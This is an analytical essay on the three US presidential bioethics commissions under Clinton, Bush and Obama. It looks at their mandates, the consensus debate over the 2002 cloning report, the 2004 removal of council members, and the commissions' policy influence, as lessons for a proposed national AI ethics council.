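# US Presidential Bioethics Commissions as a Model for a National AI Ethics Council

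## The three commissions and what each was asked to do

Some American senators, scholars and think tanks want a national council on the ethics of artificial intelligence, modeled on the commissions that advised Presidents Bill Clinton, George W. Bush and Barack Obama on bioethics, the ethics of medicine and biology. Senators Cruz and Warnock propose a 17-member council in the *Human Dignity and Emerging Technologies Act* (2026). The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, already runs a private one, whose founding statement is Boyd, Drexel and Elmore's *Off-Loading Ourselves*.

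Many people who draw the comparison have Bush's council in mind. In *A President's Council on Artificial Intelligence*, published in The New Atlantis, M. Anthony Mills calls for a White House council on AI modeled on it. But Bush's council differed from the other two commissions in that the president explicitly allowed its members to disagree.

### What a presidential advisory commission is

A presidential advisory commission is a panel of people, mostly from outside government, whom a president appoints to study a subject and give advice. The president creates it by executive order, which needs no vote of Congress, and can end it the same way. Members serve part-time. The Department of Health and Human Services provided money and administrative support for the three bioethics commissions, and each was to last two years under its founding order unless the president extended it.

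The Federal Advisory Committee Act has governed most such panels since 1972. *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)* (Stuessy and Marchsteiner, 2024), a guide for members of Congress, explains the act's requirements. A committee must file a charter defining its mission and duties before it meets. Its membership must be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented." It must normally meet in public and let the public inspect its records. It can only advise, and federal officials make the final decision on its recommendations.

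The rule on balance is looser for committees set up by a president. An agency that sets up a committee at its own discretion has to submit a plan showing how it will find a cross-section of members, whereas a president decides how to balance the committee while drafting the order. Only about 3 percent of the 1,021 committees that existed in the 2023 fiscal year were based on a presidential directive.

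The three bioethics commissions' recommendations were not binding. All three founding orders also ruled out the review and approval of specific research projects.

### The three side by side

*Building the Next Bioethics Commission* (Capron, 2017) lists the major publications of every federal bioethics body since 1974. Alexander Capron, a law professor who sat on the Clinton commission, compiled the list, which shows three bodies with roughly similar output.

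| | Clinton commission | Bush council | Obama commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full name | National Bioethics Advisory Commission (NBAC) | President's Council on Bioethics | Presidential Commission for the Study of Bioethical Issues |
| Founding order | Executive Order 12975, 3 October 1995 | Executive Order 13237, 28 November 2001 | Executive Order 13521, 24 November 2009 |
| Chair | Harold Shapiro | Leon Kass until late 2005, then Edmund Pellegrino | Amy Gutmann |
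| Size | Up to 15 members, raised to 18 in 1996 | Up to 18 | Up to 13 |
| Kind of member | From outside government; about half scientists, at least three from the general public (1999 rules) | No federal employees; science, medicine, law, government, philosophy, theology, other humanities and social sciences | Similar fields, plus engineering and bioethics; one to three members from the executive branch |
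| Core of the mandate | "Provide advice and make recommendations" on research policy | "Undertake fundamental inquiry"; set out competing moral positions | "Recommend any legal, regulatory, or policy actions" |
| Publications, on Capron's list | 6 reports | 6 reports, 2 white papers, 2 collections of readings or essays | 10 reports |
| End | Term ran out on 3 October 2001 | Disbanded June 2009; Obama's order replaced it that November | Last meeting August 2016; mandate lapsed in 2017 with no successor |

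Kass, a physician and University of Chicago professor, chaired the Bush council until late 2005, and Pellegrino led it after that. Three of its ten publications date from 2008, including a white paper on how to determine that someone has died. Even so, the council as a whole is still associated with Kass. Briggle (2010), a philosopher's history of these bodies, discusses "the Kass Council" at length, and another assessment is titled *In Qualified Praise of the Leon Kass Council On Bioethics*.

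Clinton (1995) told his commission to advise the National Science and Technology Council, a White House body that coordinates science policy. The commission's first priorities were the protection of research participants and the handling of genetic information. It could choose other topics, but only with the council's approval. Obama (2009) asked his commission for policies and practices that would keep research, health care and innovation ethically responsible, and suggested subjects including "the application of neuro- and robotic sciences."

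Bush's order, published in the Federal Register as *Creation of the President's Council on Bioethics* (2001), has a different emphasis. It gives the council five functions, from fundamental inquiry to providing a forum for national discussion, and recommending policy is not one of them. Bush also told the members to be guided by the need to set out the "complex and often competing moral positions" on an issue "rather than by an overriding concern to find consensus." They could offer several views instead of one.

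Bush permitted his council to disagree but did not require it to, and the council did recommend policies. Clinton and Obama did not explicitly demand consensus either; the members of their commissions brought the habit of seeking it with them. In *A Broader Bioethics*, Schwartz (2017) argues that commentators make too much of the contrast. He points out that all the national commissions drew on a wide range of professions, kept bioethicists in the minority, and spent most of their time on either research with human subjects or new biotechnology. He seems right about the structure, but the dispute over purpose was real, and advocates of an AI council have inherited it.

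### Consensus or competing positions

The Clinton and Obama commissions followed a tradition dating to the first federal bioethics bodies of the 1970s. In that tradition, members take a hard question, hear witnesses, debate, and look for conclusions that all or nearly all of them can endorse, then recommend what officials should do. According to Capron, the Bush council was the only bioethics commission without a strong drive toward consensus.

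Kass thought this tradition was too narrow. He wanted a "richer bioethics," which Schwartz quotes him as defining by its reflection on "the full range of human goods at stake." The usual method, as Kass saw it, was to check whether a new technique violated any of a short list of principles, such as safety, consent and fair access. Those principles concern means. Kass also wanted to ask about ends, including whether a goal was worth having and what pursuing it would do to parenthood or old age, for example. Even if a cloning technique were safe and everyone involved consented, there would still be the question of whether parents should be able to choose a child's entire genetic makeup. Briggle, as quoted by Mills, calls this approach "rich public bioethics."

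There was also a political argument. In *Reflections on Public Bioethics* (2005), Kass, the council's chairman, complained that earlier commissions had shielded these subjects from ordinary politics. He wrote that they were full of academic experts who shared the scientists' outlook and would bless whatever scientists proposed "after a suitable amount of hand-wringing," so their agreement meant little. He described his own body as a council *on* bioethics, not a council *of* bioethicists, with members who reflected the country's real divisions. *On Bioethics in Public*, published in The New Atlantis, reports a harsher charge from a scholar named Evans, who held that the debate had been narrowed deliberately and that this served to protect research from public oversight.

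This description of the Clinton commission is exaggerated. In 1999 it recommended that federal agencies not fund stem cell research on embryos made solely for research or on embryos made by cloning. Some scientists wanted to do that research. The evidence is in a footnote in the Bush council's own first report.

### The 2002 cloning report

That first report, the President's Council on Bioethics' *Human Cloning and Human Dignity* (2002), is the best example of what Kass's method produced. The members discussed cloning in twelve ninety-minute sessions over four meetings between January and June 2002, and Kass sent the report to Bush on 10 July.

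The science sets up the quarrel. To clone a mammal, a researcher removes the nucleus from an egg, puts in the nucleus of a body cell from an existing individual, and prompts the egg to divide. The outcome is an embryo with virtually the same genes as that individual. In reproductive cloning someone transfers the embryo to a womb in order to produce a child. In research cloning scientists study the embryo or take stem cells from it, which destroys it. The first step is identical in both. (The council refused these common labels and wrote "cloning-to-produce-children" and "cloning-for-biomedical-research," on the ground that loaded terms can settle a moral question before anyone has argued it.)

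A legislature that wants to prevent cloned children can draw the line in two places. It can ban creating any cloned embryo, which is stricter but also stops the research. Or it can ban only transferring a cloned embryo to a womb, which allows the research but leaves cloned embryos in laboratories where someone might misuse them. Congress had tried to legislate in 1998 and again in 2001–2002. Nearly everyone wanted to outlaw reproductive cloning, but both attempts had failed because the two sides could not agree about research.

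The council unanimously held that reproductive cloning was unethical and that federal law should ban it, whether or not it was publicly funded. Members split ten to seven on research cloning.

The ten, who included Kass, the political scientist Francis Fukuyama and the legal scholar Mary Ann Glendon, recommended a four-year moratorium. It would have covered private companies as well as universities and lapsed unless Congress took further action. During the moratorium, the government would review embryo research, the genetic testing of embryos, and the genetic modification of embryos, eggs and sperm. The ten argued that creating human embryos to experiment on them crossed a serious moral boundary, that the country had not properly debated it, and that no animal experiments yet showed the research to be necessary. They also argued that a pause would give supporters of the research a reason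 to help write rules, because otherwise they could continue without them.

The seven, among them the biologist Elizabeth Blackburn and the philosopher Michael Sandel, recommended that research cloning go ahead promptly under regulation. They wanted the government to license every project in advance, keep a register of each cloned embryo, forbid the sale of embryos, protect women who donated eggs, and allow no embryo to develop past about fourteen days. Their main argument was that only the research itself could show what it was worth, because animal models could not supply the needed understanding of human disease. They also found it odd to halt work on cloned embryos while research on other embryos continued with hardly any regulation. (Two of the seven, Blackburn and the ethicist William May, lost their seats in 2004.)

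Seventeen of the council's eighteen members split ten to seven. PBS NewsHour's *President's Council Rejects Complete Cloning Ban* (2002) noted that one member took no position. Stephen Carter, a Yale law professor, is the only member missing from both lists.

The ten-to-seven vote is an imperfect measure of moral opinion on the council, though people usually cite it as if it were an accurate one. Members also recorded their positions on research cloning by itself, which showed divisions that a vote on a single recommendation would have hidden. Seven favored permitting it with regulation, three favored a moratorium and seven favored a ban. The majority of ten therefore appears to have combined the seven who wanted a ban with the three who wanted to wait. The same chapter mentions "a few" members who approved of the research in principle but were reluctant to allow it yet, because evidence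 or regulation was lacking or out of respect for opponents. The tally doesn't name members, but if those few were the three, then a majority of the voting members saw nothing wrong in principle with the research that a majority voted to suspend.

The two groups also disagreed less than Kass suggested. In his covering letter to Bush, he credited the proposal for a federal review to "the same ten-Member majority." But the seven members in the minority also asked for a thorough federal review of embryo research, though with a smaller scope. Both groups insisted on regulation before any research cloning went ahead, and both wanted protection for egg donors.

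The members also agreed to put their names to the whole text. Its chapters contain the best case each side could make, and every member endorsed them as a fair account of the arguments, including those he or she rejected. The alternative, in the words of the executive summary, was to bury the differences "in search of a spurious consensus."

### What the critics of each approach get right

Capron rejects the choice that Kass set up. He argues that a well-made report can present every opposing view in full and still justify the conclusions members agree on. He saw this happen on a presidential commission in the early 1980s. When the commission took up life-sustaining treatment, some members believed it was always morally and legally wrong for a doctor to withdraw it. The commission started from a narrower point that everyone accepted, that patients should be able to refuse treatment that would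 not bring them an outcome they valued. As the discussion broadened from there, the members who had objected changed their minds. Capron argues that members who set out to record their differences may never learn how many they could have resolved. He adds that a commission's only real power is persuasion, which "is stronger with unanimity."

Kass, who developed the richer approach, partly concedes the practical point. Three years after the cloning report, he wrote that busy legislators and officials will not read and ponder a long report unless it tells them what they ought to do. This is a large concession, but it concerns recommendations rather than unanimity. The cloning report offered two sets of recommendations, so an official could pick whichever suited.

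It is harder to say whether more deliberation would have closed the gap on research cloning. After six months, the members were still split seven, three and seven. Kass came to think that the embryo question allowed no compromise. If he was right, Capron's success with life support is a poor guide, because the members there shared a premise that bore directly on the answer. But Bush had also told Kass's group at the outset that it need not agree, and people with that permission may well stop deliberating sooner. One report is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

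Capron's reply weakens Kass's complaint about easy agreement but does not refute it. Unanimity persuades outsiders only if the members might plausibly have disagreed. Capron's partial answer is that members serve staggered terms, so new ones arrive while reports are still in draft, and if they find a draft unpersuasive, something is wrong with it. This is a sensible test, but it works only if whoever appoints the new members does not choose them because they agree.

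John Arras, a philosopher on the Obama commission, once remarked that commissions working by consensus find it hard to avoid "paint-by-numbers ethics." Kaebnick (2017), who heard the remark, takes him in *Public Practices and Personal Perspectives* to have meant that members state general principles that hardly anyone disputes, such as promoting human welfare and letting people decide for themselves, then use them to support recommendations about procedure. Rebecca Dresser, who had been one of the ten on the Bush council, describes the same pattern and calls the likely result a "bland and anemic bioethics." Commissions leave out the harder questions, such as what to do when two accepted principles conflict or when people understand dignity in incompatible ways, because fewer members would sign a report that addressed them.

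Kaebnick adds that Arras was not judging the Obama commission, whose members worked hard to consider the full range of concerns. Arras was describing a pressure on such commissions, one they can resist. The members who changed their minds about life support reached agreement on a question as morally loaded as any in medicine, and they did not do so by applying a formula.

The richer approach can also be evasive. A council that only sets out every position, however well, leaves the official with the same problem as before. Kass would have answered that the people and their representatives have to decide, and that a council's job is to make them think harder first. That is a good answer for some subjects. Kaebnick suggests as much when he says that different goals may call for different kinds of deliberation. Protecting research subjects may call for usable recommendations, while something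 like human enhancement, where people disagree about what a good life is, may call for open-ended inquiry. The cloning report contains some of each, because the council's members agreed on some questions and argued over the rest.

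## Independence from the president

An advisory body is independent of a president if it can reach conclusions he dislikes, publish them and carry on working. Its independence depends on who appoints and can remove its members, who picks its topics and who can shut it down. Timing also matters, because advice that arrives after a president has announced his decision can do little more than endorse the decision or embarrass him.

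Presidents held most of these powers over the three bioethics commissions. They chose every member, and each could end his commission by order or let it lapse. Under Bush's founding order, members served renewable two-year terms and could stay on after a term expired until the president named a successor. Bush could therefore replace a member at the end of a term without firing anyone. He could also fire members, since they served at the president's pleasure, as the libertarian magazine Reason points out in *Bioethics Blast from the Past*.

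The choice of topics was less one-sided. Schwartz notes that all three commissions could choose their own subjects, but each had to study a new biotechnology early on: cloning under Clinton, stem cells under Bush, and synthetic biology, the engineering of living organisms, under Obama. Schwartz thinks time is probably a commission's scarcest resource, so an urgent request from the White House can displace work the members had planned.

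### The arms-length model

Schwartz calls the usual arrangement an "arms-length model." The government pays for the commission, answers its questions and often suggests a topic, then leaves the members to deliberate and write as they see fit. The advice is about as independent as advice from a government-funded group can be, and officials often ignore or reject it. In the alternative, which no national bioethics commission in the United States has used, advisers and officials work together day to day. Their advice might fit the officials' problems better, but outsiders would have more reason to distrust it.

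The model covers what happens after members receive their task, but not how they are appointed. Critics of the Bush council thought the president had interfered in the appointments. A president who picks sympathetic members has less need to interfere in their work later.

### The removal of Blackburn and May

Anderson's *Bush dismisses council members* reports that on 27 February 2004 the White House personnel office told two members of Bush's bioethics council, the cell biologist Elizabeth Blackburn and the ethicist William May, that the council no longer needed them. Both had wanted research cloning to go ahead. Bush filled their seats, and one vacant since Stephen Carter resigned in September 2002, with the neurosurgeon Benjamin Carson and two political scientists, Peter Lawler and Diana Schaub.

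A week later, Blackburn and Janet Rowley, a University of Chicago biologist still on the council, published a critique in *PLoS Biology*. *Reason as Our Guide* (Blackburn and Rowley, 2004) mentions the dismissals only in a note to the list of members. It criticizes the science in two council reports, *Beyond Therapy*, on using biotechnology to enhance healthy people, and *Monitoring Stem Cell Research*. The council had declined to make changes that the two scientists requested. For example, *Beyond Therapy* quoted a researcher as saying that the real goal of research on aging was "to keep people alive forever." Blackburn and Rowley wanted the report to include quotations from more typical researchers as well, but the council did not add them. The report also stressed a link between long life and low fertility, although the council had access to research showing that neither necessarily affects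 the other.

The two scientists objected that the council's report understated how much better researchers understood embryonic stem cells than most adult ones. This was politically awkward because, according to California Healthline's *Two Scientists Say President's Council on Bioethics Skews Research for Political Reasons*, Bush had called adult stem cells a "promising alternative" when he restricted funding for embryonic ones.

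Blackburn went further in the New England Journal of Medicine on 1 April. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *President's Council on Bioethics* (2004), she wrote that the council had left out a dissenting opinion she submitted, despite assurances that its reports would represent every member's views. Meanwhile, Arthur Caplan, a bioethicist at the University of Pennsylvania, had sent Bush a protest letter signed by about 180 bioethicists. They predicted in the letter, which BioWorld quotes, that the new members would share the views of the majority and the chair, so that "the credibility of the council is severely compromised."

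In *We Don't Play Politics with Science* (Washington Post, 2004), Kass had already called the main accusation, that Bush had stacked the council, "malicious and false." He pointed out that the cloning report argued both sides and that the members had approved the stem cell report unanimously. He also denied that Blackburn's opinions had anything to do with her replacement, saying that the council needed different expertise as it moved from reproduction and genetics toward neuroscience and behavior. *A Bush Bioethics Brawl* (Zorich, 2004) quotes him as calling the council "diverse by design." Kass added that any member could attach a personal dissent to a report, and that Blackburn had signed both reports she was criticizing without doing so.

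The reason for May's departure is less clear. In a statement that National Review's *Bioethics Ftr* printed in full, he said he had completed a two-year term "with great pleasure," as he had expected to when he accepted the appointment. He praised Kass for developing both sides of each issue and offered to serve as a consultant. Kass said that May had wanted to leave. But May told the Baltimore Sun that leaving wasn't his choice, according to *Passing on the Right* (2004), a law journal article critical of the council. May's two statements are compatible if he had expected to serve two years, would have stayed longer, and was never offered the chance, but they are hard to reconcile with Kass's account. At the time, Reason's *Leon Kass Learns to Spin* speculated that May had offended the White House in December by criticizing Bush's Medicare drug plan.

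### Effect and motive

Fifteen members stayed: all ten supporters of the moratorium on research cloning and five of its seven opponents. Slate looked up what the newcomers had written and found that Schaub had described cloning for research as "slavery plus abortion" and that Carson's name was on a petition against all human cloning. Lawler told a newspaper that he did not oppose research cloning, though he was fiercely opposed to abortion. Judging by the members' known views, a ten-to-seven split had become at least twelve to five.

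The motive for Blackburn's removal is harder to establish. Rowley signed the same critique and kept her seat. Michael Gazzaniga, the council's other full-time scientist, said he supported the two women "100%" and also kept his seat. By Slate's count, Blackburn had missed about half of the meetings, though she said she had spent a great deal of time on the written reports. But California Healthline, citing the Boston Globe, reported that the White House removed her shortly after she showed Kass the critique and told him she had submitted it for publication.

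The council's later work does not fit Kass's explanation well. In March 2004, a council spokeswoman told American Medical News that the council did not expect to work on stem cells for some time (*Membership shifts for bioethics council*, 2004). Yet the list of publications that Capron compiled includes a 2005 council white paper on alternative sources of pluripotent stem cells, which can become any tissue. The list includes no report on neuroscience, and the closest is the 2008 paper on determining death. The council's plans may have changed, and Kass may have meant what he said, but it seems more likely than not that Blackburn's disagreements counted against her. This evidence does not show who in the White House made the decision, or whether Kass asked for it.

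Kass and Blackburn also disagreed about whether she had ever formally dissented. She had certainly dissented in print. In November 2003 she, Rowley and Gazzaniga published a critical commentary on *Beyond Therapy*, but it appeared in an edition from the Dana Foundation, a private charity. In 2002 Gazzaniga had made a related complaint that many members learned the majority had moved to a moratorium only when they saw the draft of the final cloning report. These complaints are about the chair's control over drafts, which a president can influence only by choosing the chair. Kass himself did not keep much distance from politics. After Bush's re-election he circulated a memo to try to lobby Congress on bioethics, and American Medical News (2005) suggested that his critics might resent this even more than the removals.

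The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, argued that the removals broke the spirit, "if not the letter," of the Federal Advisory Committee Act's rule on balance. They may not have broken the letter because presidents have wide discretion over how to balance their own committees.

### Advice after the decision

Caplan had made a broader case against the council a year earlier in *Free the National Bioethics Commission*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology. He argued that political operatives treat appointments to bioethics commissions much like Supreme Court appointments and judge them by abortion politics alone. In his view, Bush had chosen the chair, staff director and members to match his own opposition to abortion. Caplan also complained that Bush had settled his policies on stem cells and both kinds of cloning without waiting for the council's advice.

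The charge about appointments needs some qualification. Bush opposed all human cloning, but the council's majority asked only for a pause in research cloning. A council picked purely for obedience would have supported his position in full.

Caplan's criticism of the timing is better supported, at least for stem cells. Bush announced his funding policy and his plan for a council on the same day, 9 August 2001, and the council first met the following January. "That's not exactly getting advice, that's getting applause," Caplan told BioWorld. Bush had taken some private advice before deciding. According to Slate, he asked Kass to bring someone with a different view to a White House meeting in July 2001. Kass brought his friend Daniel Callahan, but Callahan also disliked the destruction of embryos. The council had more to contribute on cloning, because Congress had not yet legislated and could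 use the council's arguments whatever Bush thought.

Caplan also faults the Clinton commission. It had barely begun when scientists announced in 1997 that they had cloned Dolly the sheep. He wrote that political events overtook the commission and it "never quite recovered its footing." This seems too harsh. Answering an urgent question is part of an adviser's job, and although the commission's first report was on cloning, four of its six reports dealt with research on people or their tissue, which was close to its original assignment.

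### How the commissions ended

Obama did not need anyone's consent to disband the Bush council in 2009. The Hastings Center's *The Next President's Council on Bioethics* reported at the time that White House officials said they wanted less philosophy and more practical policy advice. In the National Catholic Bioethics Center's *Bring Back the President's Council on Bioethics*, Joseph Meaney suspects, without offering direct evidence, that Obama feared the members' criticism of his decision to lift restrictions on funding for embryo research. Meaney also says that Obama created his own commission largely to "rubber stamp" his decisions, which is what Bush's critics had said about Kass's council.

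A president can also end a commission by doing nothing. The mandate of Obama's commission lapsed in 2017, and neither Donald Trump nor Joe Biden appointed another, despite a National Academies appeal to Biden in 2022. Trump named the first members of his council on science and technology in March 2026, according to the White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President's Council of Advisors on Science* (2026), but bioethics still has no equivalent. *Activities of national bioethics committees during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Takagi and Inoue, 2026) dates the American commission's inactivity from 2016.

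Some conservatives want the Bush model back. Shortly before Trump returned to office, Meaney asked him to revive it. An essay in Public Discourse, written before the 2024 election, proposed a new council that would "depoliticize" subjects such as abortion and transgender medicine by entrusting them to thoughtful experts. It also called for the president to set out a moral vision first, as Bush had done. This is the sequence Caplan objected to, in which the president announces a moral vision and then appoints the experts. The essay argues that Bush's council had room to work because he and his allies took the political attacks themselves. That may be true of the daily quarrels in Washington, but it does not help a council member who disagrees with the president.

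### Remedies

Caplan and Capron both want Congress to help create the next commission, but they disagree about who should choose its members. Capron would let the president appoint them, with a statute setting some of their tasks and the president or the commission adding others. Caplan would let the president and Congress fill only a minority of the seats. The National Academies or other academic associations would fill the rest, and Congress would approve the chair.

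Past experience favors Capron's version. Congress authorized the commission of the early 1980s, which reached agreement on life support, and President Carter appointed its first eleven members. It survived the change from Carter to Reagan and published twelve reports and other volumes. Later in the decade, Congress gave a board of six senators and six representatives the power to appoint a Biomedical Ethics Advisory Committee. Disputes over abortion delayed the committee's creation by more than two years, and it expired in September 1989, as *In Qualified Praise of the Leon Kass Council On Bioethics* recounts. Capron lists no publications by the committee. These are only two cases, but the second suggests that moving appointments to Congress can bring in the same abortion politics Caplan hoped to escape.

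Giving most of the seats to academic bodies might avoid that deadlock, but it would also revive Kass's complaint that academic experts largely share the scientists' outlook. Conservatives who agree with him would be unlikely to accept the National Academies as neutral.

Staggered terms can delay a president from replacing a commission's members, but they don't prevent it. The early 1980s commission had staggered terms, and Reagan still filled eight vacancies in little more than two years. Written qualifications for members can help if they are hard to change. In 2026 a judge found that several of the 13 people Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. had appointed to the federal vaccine advisory committee were not qualified under its charter, and nullified the committee's decisions. Kennedy's department then issued a revised charter with broader criteria, according to CIDRAP's *Trump executive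 order directs CDC to 'realign' childhood vaccine recommendations*. If the qualifications had been in a statute, the department would have needed Congress to change them.

Capron also proposes giving the commission no end date, and cites France as an example. The French government set up its National Consultative Ethics Committee in February 1983, and Takagi and Inoue call it the first standing body of its kind. Capron reports that successive presidents have appointed new members as terms expired. The president, Parliament, government departments, universities and the public can refer questions to the committee, which had issued more than 120 reports by 2017. A standing committee is also already in place when an emergency begins. In March 2020, the French committee was among the first six to publish on the ethics of the COVID-19 pandemic, while the United States had no commission to consult.

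France's national ethics committee has outlasted governments it advised, but this does not prove that it is independent of them. A committee could also last a long time by never displeasing a president, and Capron gives no example of the French committee defying one.

*A survey of national ethics and bioethics committees* (Köhler, Reis and Saxena, 2020) reports 2018 responses from 87 committees in 84 countries. Only 35 expressed no concerns about their independence, which suggests that the problem is common. Governments appointed the members of 61 committees and the chairs of 41. Köhler and colleagues recommend that committees have a legal basis, which 46 already had, but at least 11 of those 46 were not among the 35 that expressed no concerns. At least nine of the 35 had members appointed by the government. The committees were reporting on themselves, and their concerns may have been slight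 or serious, so the figures cannot show which design is better. They do suggest that neither a legal basis nor the method of appointment by itself determines whether a committee has concerns about its independence.

Independence itself is also open to objection. Eric Meslin, a bioethicist who signed Caplan's letter, once asked whether the country was ready for standing commissions that span administrations, perhaps with power to compel replies or even decide issues. First Things' *Power to the Bioethicists, Right On!* took this as a sign that bioethicists want power over public policy. That worry is reasonable if a commission can decide issues, but much weaker if it can only advise, because elected officials can ignore its advice.

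A statute with no end date would have addressed the events of 2009, when a president closed one commission, and 2017, when a president failed to replace another. But it would not have kept Blackburn on the council. That would have required giving members a single fixed term, so they could not hope for reappointment, and protecting them from removal for their opinions.

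## Influence on policy

A commission influences policy when its work changes how people act or think about an issue. An agency or legislature may adopt a recommendation, or officials may take up an issue they had neglected. A politician may cite the commission to deflect criticism of a decision or to excuse delaying one. A report may also educate the public or a profession, for example by changing how doctors treat dying patients.

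Adoption of a commission's recommendations is the easiest sign of influence to observe, but it does not prove influence. If an agency issues a rule a year after a commission recommends it, the agency may have been drafting the rule already, or both may have been reacting to the same scandal. Establishing influence requires evidence of what the agency would have done without the commission's report.

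A report can lose the political argument and still become the starting point for later debates, as Gray (1995) points out in *Bioethics Commissions*. He gives the example of a commission on the cost of medical care around 1930. Its work had no success with legislators, but people in health policy were still discussing it sixty years later.

### Two attempts to count

Researchers have systematically followed up recommendations from two of the three presidential commissions. RAND's *The National Bioethics Advisory Commission* (2003), by Elisa Eiseman, covers all six of the Clinton commission's reports, which contained 120 recommendations. It traces how the president, Congress, federal agencies, professional societies, foundations, other countries and international organizations responded to each report. Eiseman found that Congress had passed no legislation based on the recommendations, but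 that agencies that fund much of the federal research on human participants, especially the National Institutes of Health (NIH), had adopted several and issued guidelines based on them.

"Several" out of 120 is not many, though a count like this gives a small change of wording the same weight as a new federal office. Two of the six reports date from 2001, so officials had at most about two years to act on them. Eiseman also prepared the study for the commission she was assessing. Her method can show who responded and how, but it is weaker at showing whether NIH would have written similar guidelines anyway.

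On 20 May 2010, scientists at the J. Craig Venter Institute unveiled a bacterial cell controlled by a synthetic genome, and Obama asked his bioethics commission for a study the same day, according to *The governance of synthetic biology* (2012). In its first report, *New Directions* (2010), published that December, the commission judged the risks to be limited and saw no reason for new federal regulation or a moratorium. Its 18 recommendations included a continuing review of the field led by the White House and a risk assessment before any synthetic organism was released outdoors.

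The Woodrow Wilson International Center for Scholars, a Washington research institute, put a scorecard on the recommendations online in early 2012 and invited users to send in additions. At first, the scorecard listed no recommendations as fulfilled and seven as having led to no federal activity, which the Center for Genetics and Society criticized in *Synthetic Biology Policy Gets Dismal Score Card*. In a later booklet on its work, the Wilson Center (2016) wrote that the government had fully carried out relatively few of the recommendations within 18 months, and that most were still unfulfilled in 2016.

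The scorecard was stricter than the commission, which asked for action within 18 months on only seven recommendations, and then only for "initial action." Counting federal activity is also a poor way to measure whether the government followed the commission's main conclusion, because a government can follow advice not to regulate by doing nothing. Where an agency did act, the scorecard cannot show whether it was already planning to. Still, these limits don't easily explain why most of the recommendations remained unfulfilled in 2016, when Obama, who had requested the report, was still president.

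### Cloning and stem cells under Clinton

The response to the Clinton commission's cloning report shows that a president can adopt a commission's advice almost completely without the law changing. After news of Dolly the sheep broke in February 1997, Clinton asked the commission to review human cloning. In March, before it reported, he barred federal funding for human cloning and asked private scientists to hold off voluntarily. The commission released its report on Saturday, 7 June, according to Religion News Service's *Bioethics panel* (1997). On Monday, Clinton formally accepted it and sent Congress a bill.

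The White House's *President Clinton Announces Cloning Prohibition Act of 1997* (1997) describes a bill that closely followed the report. The bill, which Congress never passed, would have banned for five years any attempt to create a child by cloning, without restricting the cloning of cells or animals. It would also have required the commission to report after four and a half years on whether to continue the ban.

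The gap of two days suggests that officials had started on the bill before the public saw the report. Clinton had also made his opposition clear in March. The commission seems to have added a case for making the private-sector ban legal instead of voluntary, along with an expiry date. It also gave Clinton political cover, since he could cite a unanimous panel of experts.

The 1999 stem cell report was less successful. Congress had banned federal funding for research on human embryos, and in January 1999 the director of NIH (1999) said that the ban covered extracting stem cells from an embryo. The administration held that scientists could still use federal money to study cells that someone else had extracted with private money. In July, *Feds consider supporting human embryo research* (1999) reported that the commission's draft went further and proposed amending the ban.

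Two months before the commission delivered its final report, the White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1999), dated 14 July, praised the commission's work, backed the guidelines NIH was already preparing, and announced that "no other legal actions are necessary at this time." After the report was delivered, Clinton thanked the members in his *Statement by the President* (1999) but did not commit himself to any of their recommendations. Caplan later criticized Bush for settling policy before hearing from his council, although Clinton had done much the same.

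The commission may still have had some effect on the guidelines. NIH said it had sought the commission's advice, but also that of scientists, patients, ethicists, clinicians, lawyers and members of Congress. A match between a line in the guidelines and one in the commission's report is therefore not enough to show whose advice NIH took.

A president can also benefit politically from disagreeing with a commission. In 1994, an NIH panel recommended allowing scientists, under some conditions, to create embryos for research. Clinton rejected this within hours but accepted many of the panel's other proposals, which let him look more conservative than his own experts (Brian and Cook-Deegan, 2017, *What's the Use?*). The stem cell report could have served him the same way in 1999, though his public statements don't show that he intended this.

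### The Bush council's unanimous list

The Bush council's strongest claim to have influenced a statute comes from *Reproduction and Responsibility* (2004), a report in which it sought consensus, as the other commissions had. After two years' work on fertility medicine, genetic screening and embryo research, Kass presented Bush with "a set of unanimous policy recommendations." According to the Progress Educational Trust, a British charity, the members could not agree on embryo research in general, so they kept only the prohibitions that everyone supported. These included bans on reproductive cloning, on mixing human and animal eggs and sperm, and on research with embryos after a set number of days.

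In *Bioethics council reaches consensus on assisted reproduction* (Robeznieks, 2004), council member William Hurlbut said the report was meant as a foundation for future legislation. An unlikely group, pro-choice advocates who supported embryonic stem cell research, welcomed the report in the Center for Genetics and Society's *Joint statement on the report from the President's Council on Bioethics* because it put the welfare of women and children at the center of fertility policy.

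Relias Media's *Federal ethics council releases report on ART* describes a limit the council proposed, which would have stopped researchers from transferring an embryo to a woman's uterus or an animal's body to grow organs. In 2006 Congress passed the Fetus Farming Prohibition Act, which outlaws acquiring tissue from a pregnancy that someone started for that purpose, or from a human embryo carried in an animal. The law is similar enough to the proposal that the council may well have contributed to it, but the similarity is weak evidence of influence because the practice had few defenders. Even the council's members, who disagreed about most embryo research, all opposed it.

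The council unanimously called for a federal ban on reproductive cloning in 2002 and again in 2004, but Congress did not enact one.

### The reports with the most effect

Schwartz credits only two reports by American bioethics commissions, the *Belmont Report* of 1978 and *Defining Death* of 1981, with an "indisputably transformative effect on public policy." Both are older than the three presidential commissions and came from bodies that Congress created.

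In 1974, Congress set up a national commission on protecting research participants, after a whistleblower revealed that the US Public Health Service had spent forty years observing untreated syphilis in poor Black men in Alabama. The commission's *Belmont Report* named three principles for research on people: respect for persons, beneficence (roughly, doing good and avoiding harm) and justice. Together with the commission's other reports, it shaped the federal rules under which local boards review research and participants must give informed consent.

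The early 1980s commission that reached agreement on life support also produced *Defining Death*. The report proposed a revised legal definition of death, mainly for patients whose brains had stopped working while machines kept their other organs going. Gray reported in 1995 that a majority of states had adopted the definition. Brian and Cook-Deegan wrote in 2017 that all states had passed laws modeled on the report.

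Gray's study of these two commissions is the most detailed attempt to compare their reports. He counted citations in court cases, federal regulations and journals, and in 1993 he surveyed former members and staff, 26 of whom replied. The measures often give different results. *Defining Death* was cited in only seven court cases, against 36 for the same commission's 1983 report on life-sustaining treatment, but Gray did not search state legislation, where *Defining Death* mattered most. *Protecting Human Subjects*, a dry 1981 report, had 37 citations in federal regulatory notices, more than any other report by that commission. Federal agencies eventually followed its main recommendation that they all adopt the same rules for research on people, but this apparently did not excite the people who had worked on it. Of the commission's 14 respondents, five said the report was collecting dust, and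 only two thought it had critically affected policy.

Gray had worked for one commission and advised the other, and he surveyed insiders, so his results are probably biased in favor of both. Even so, respondents regarded three of the 1970s commission's ten reports as failures. They considered only one of its successor's reports, on life-sustaining treatment, an unqualified success.

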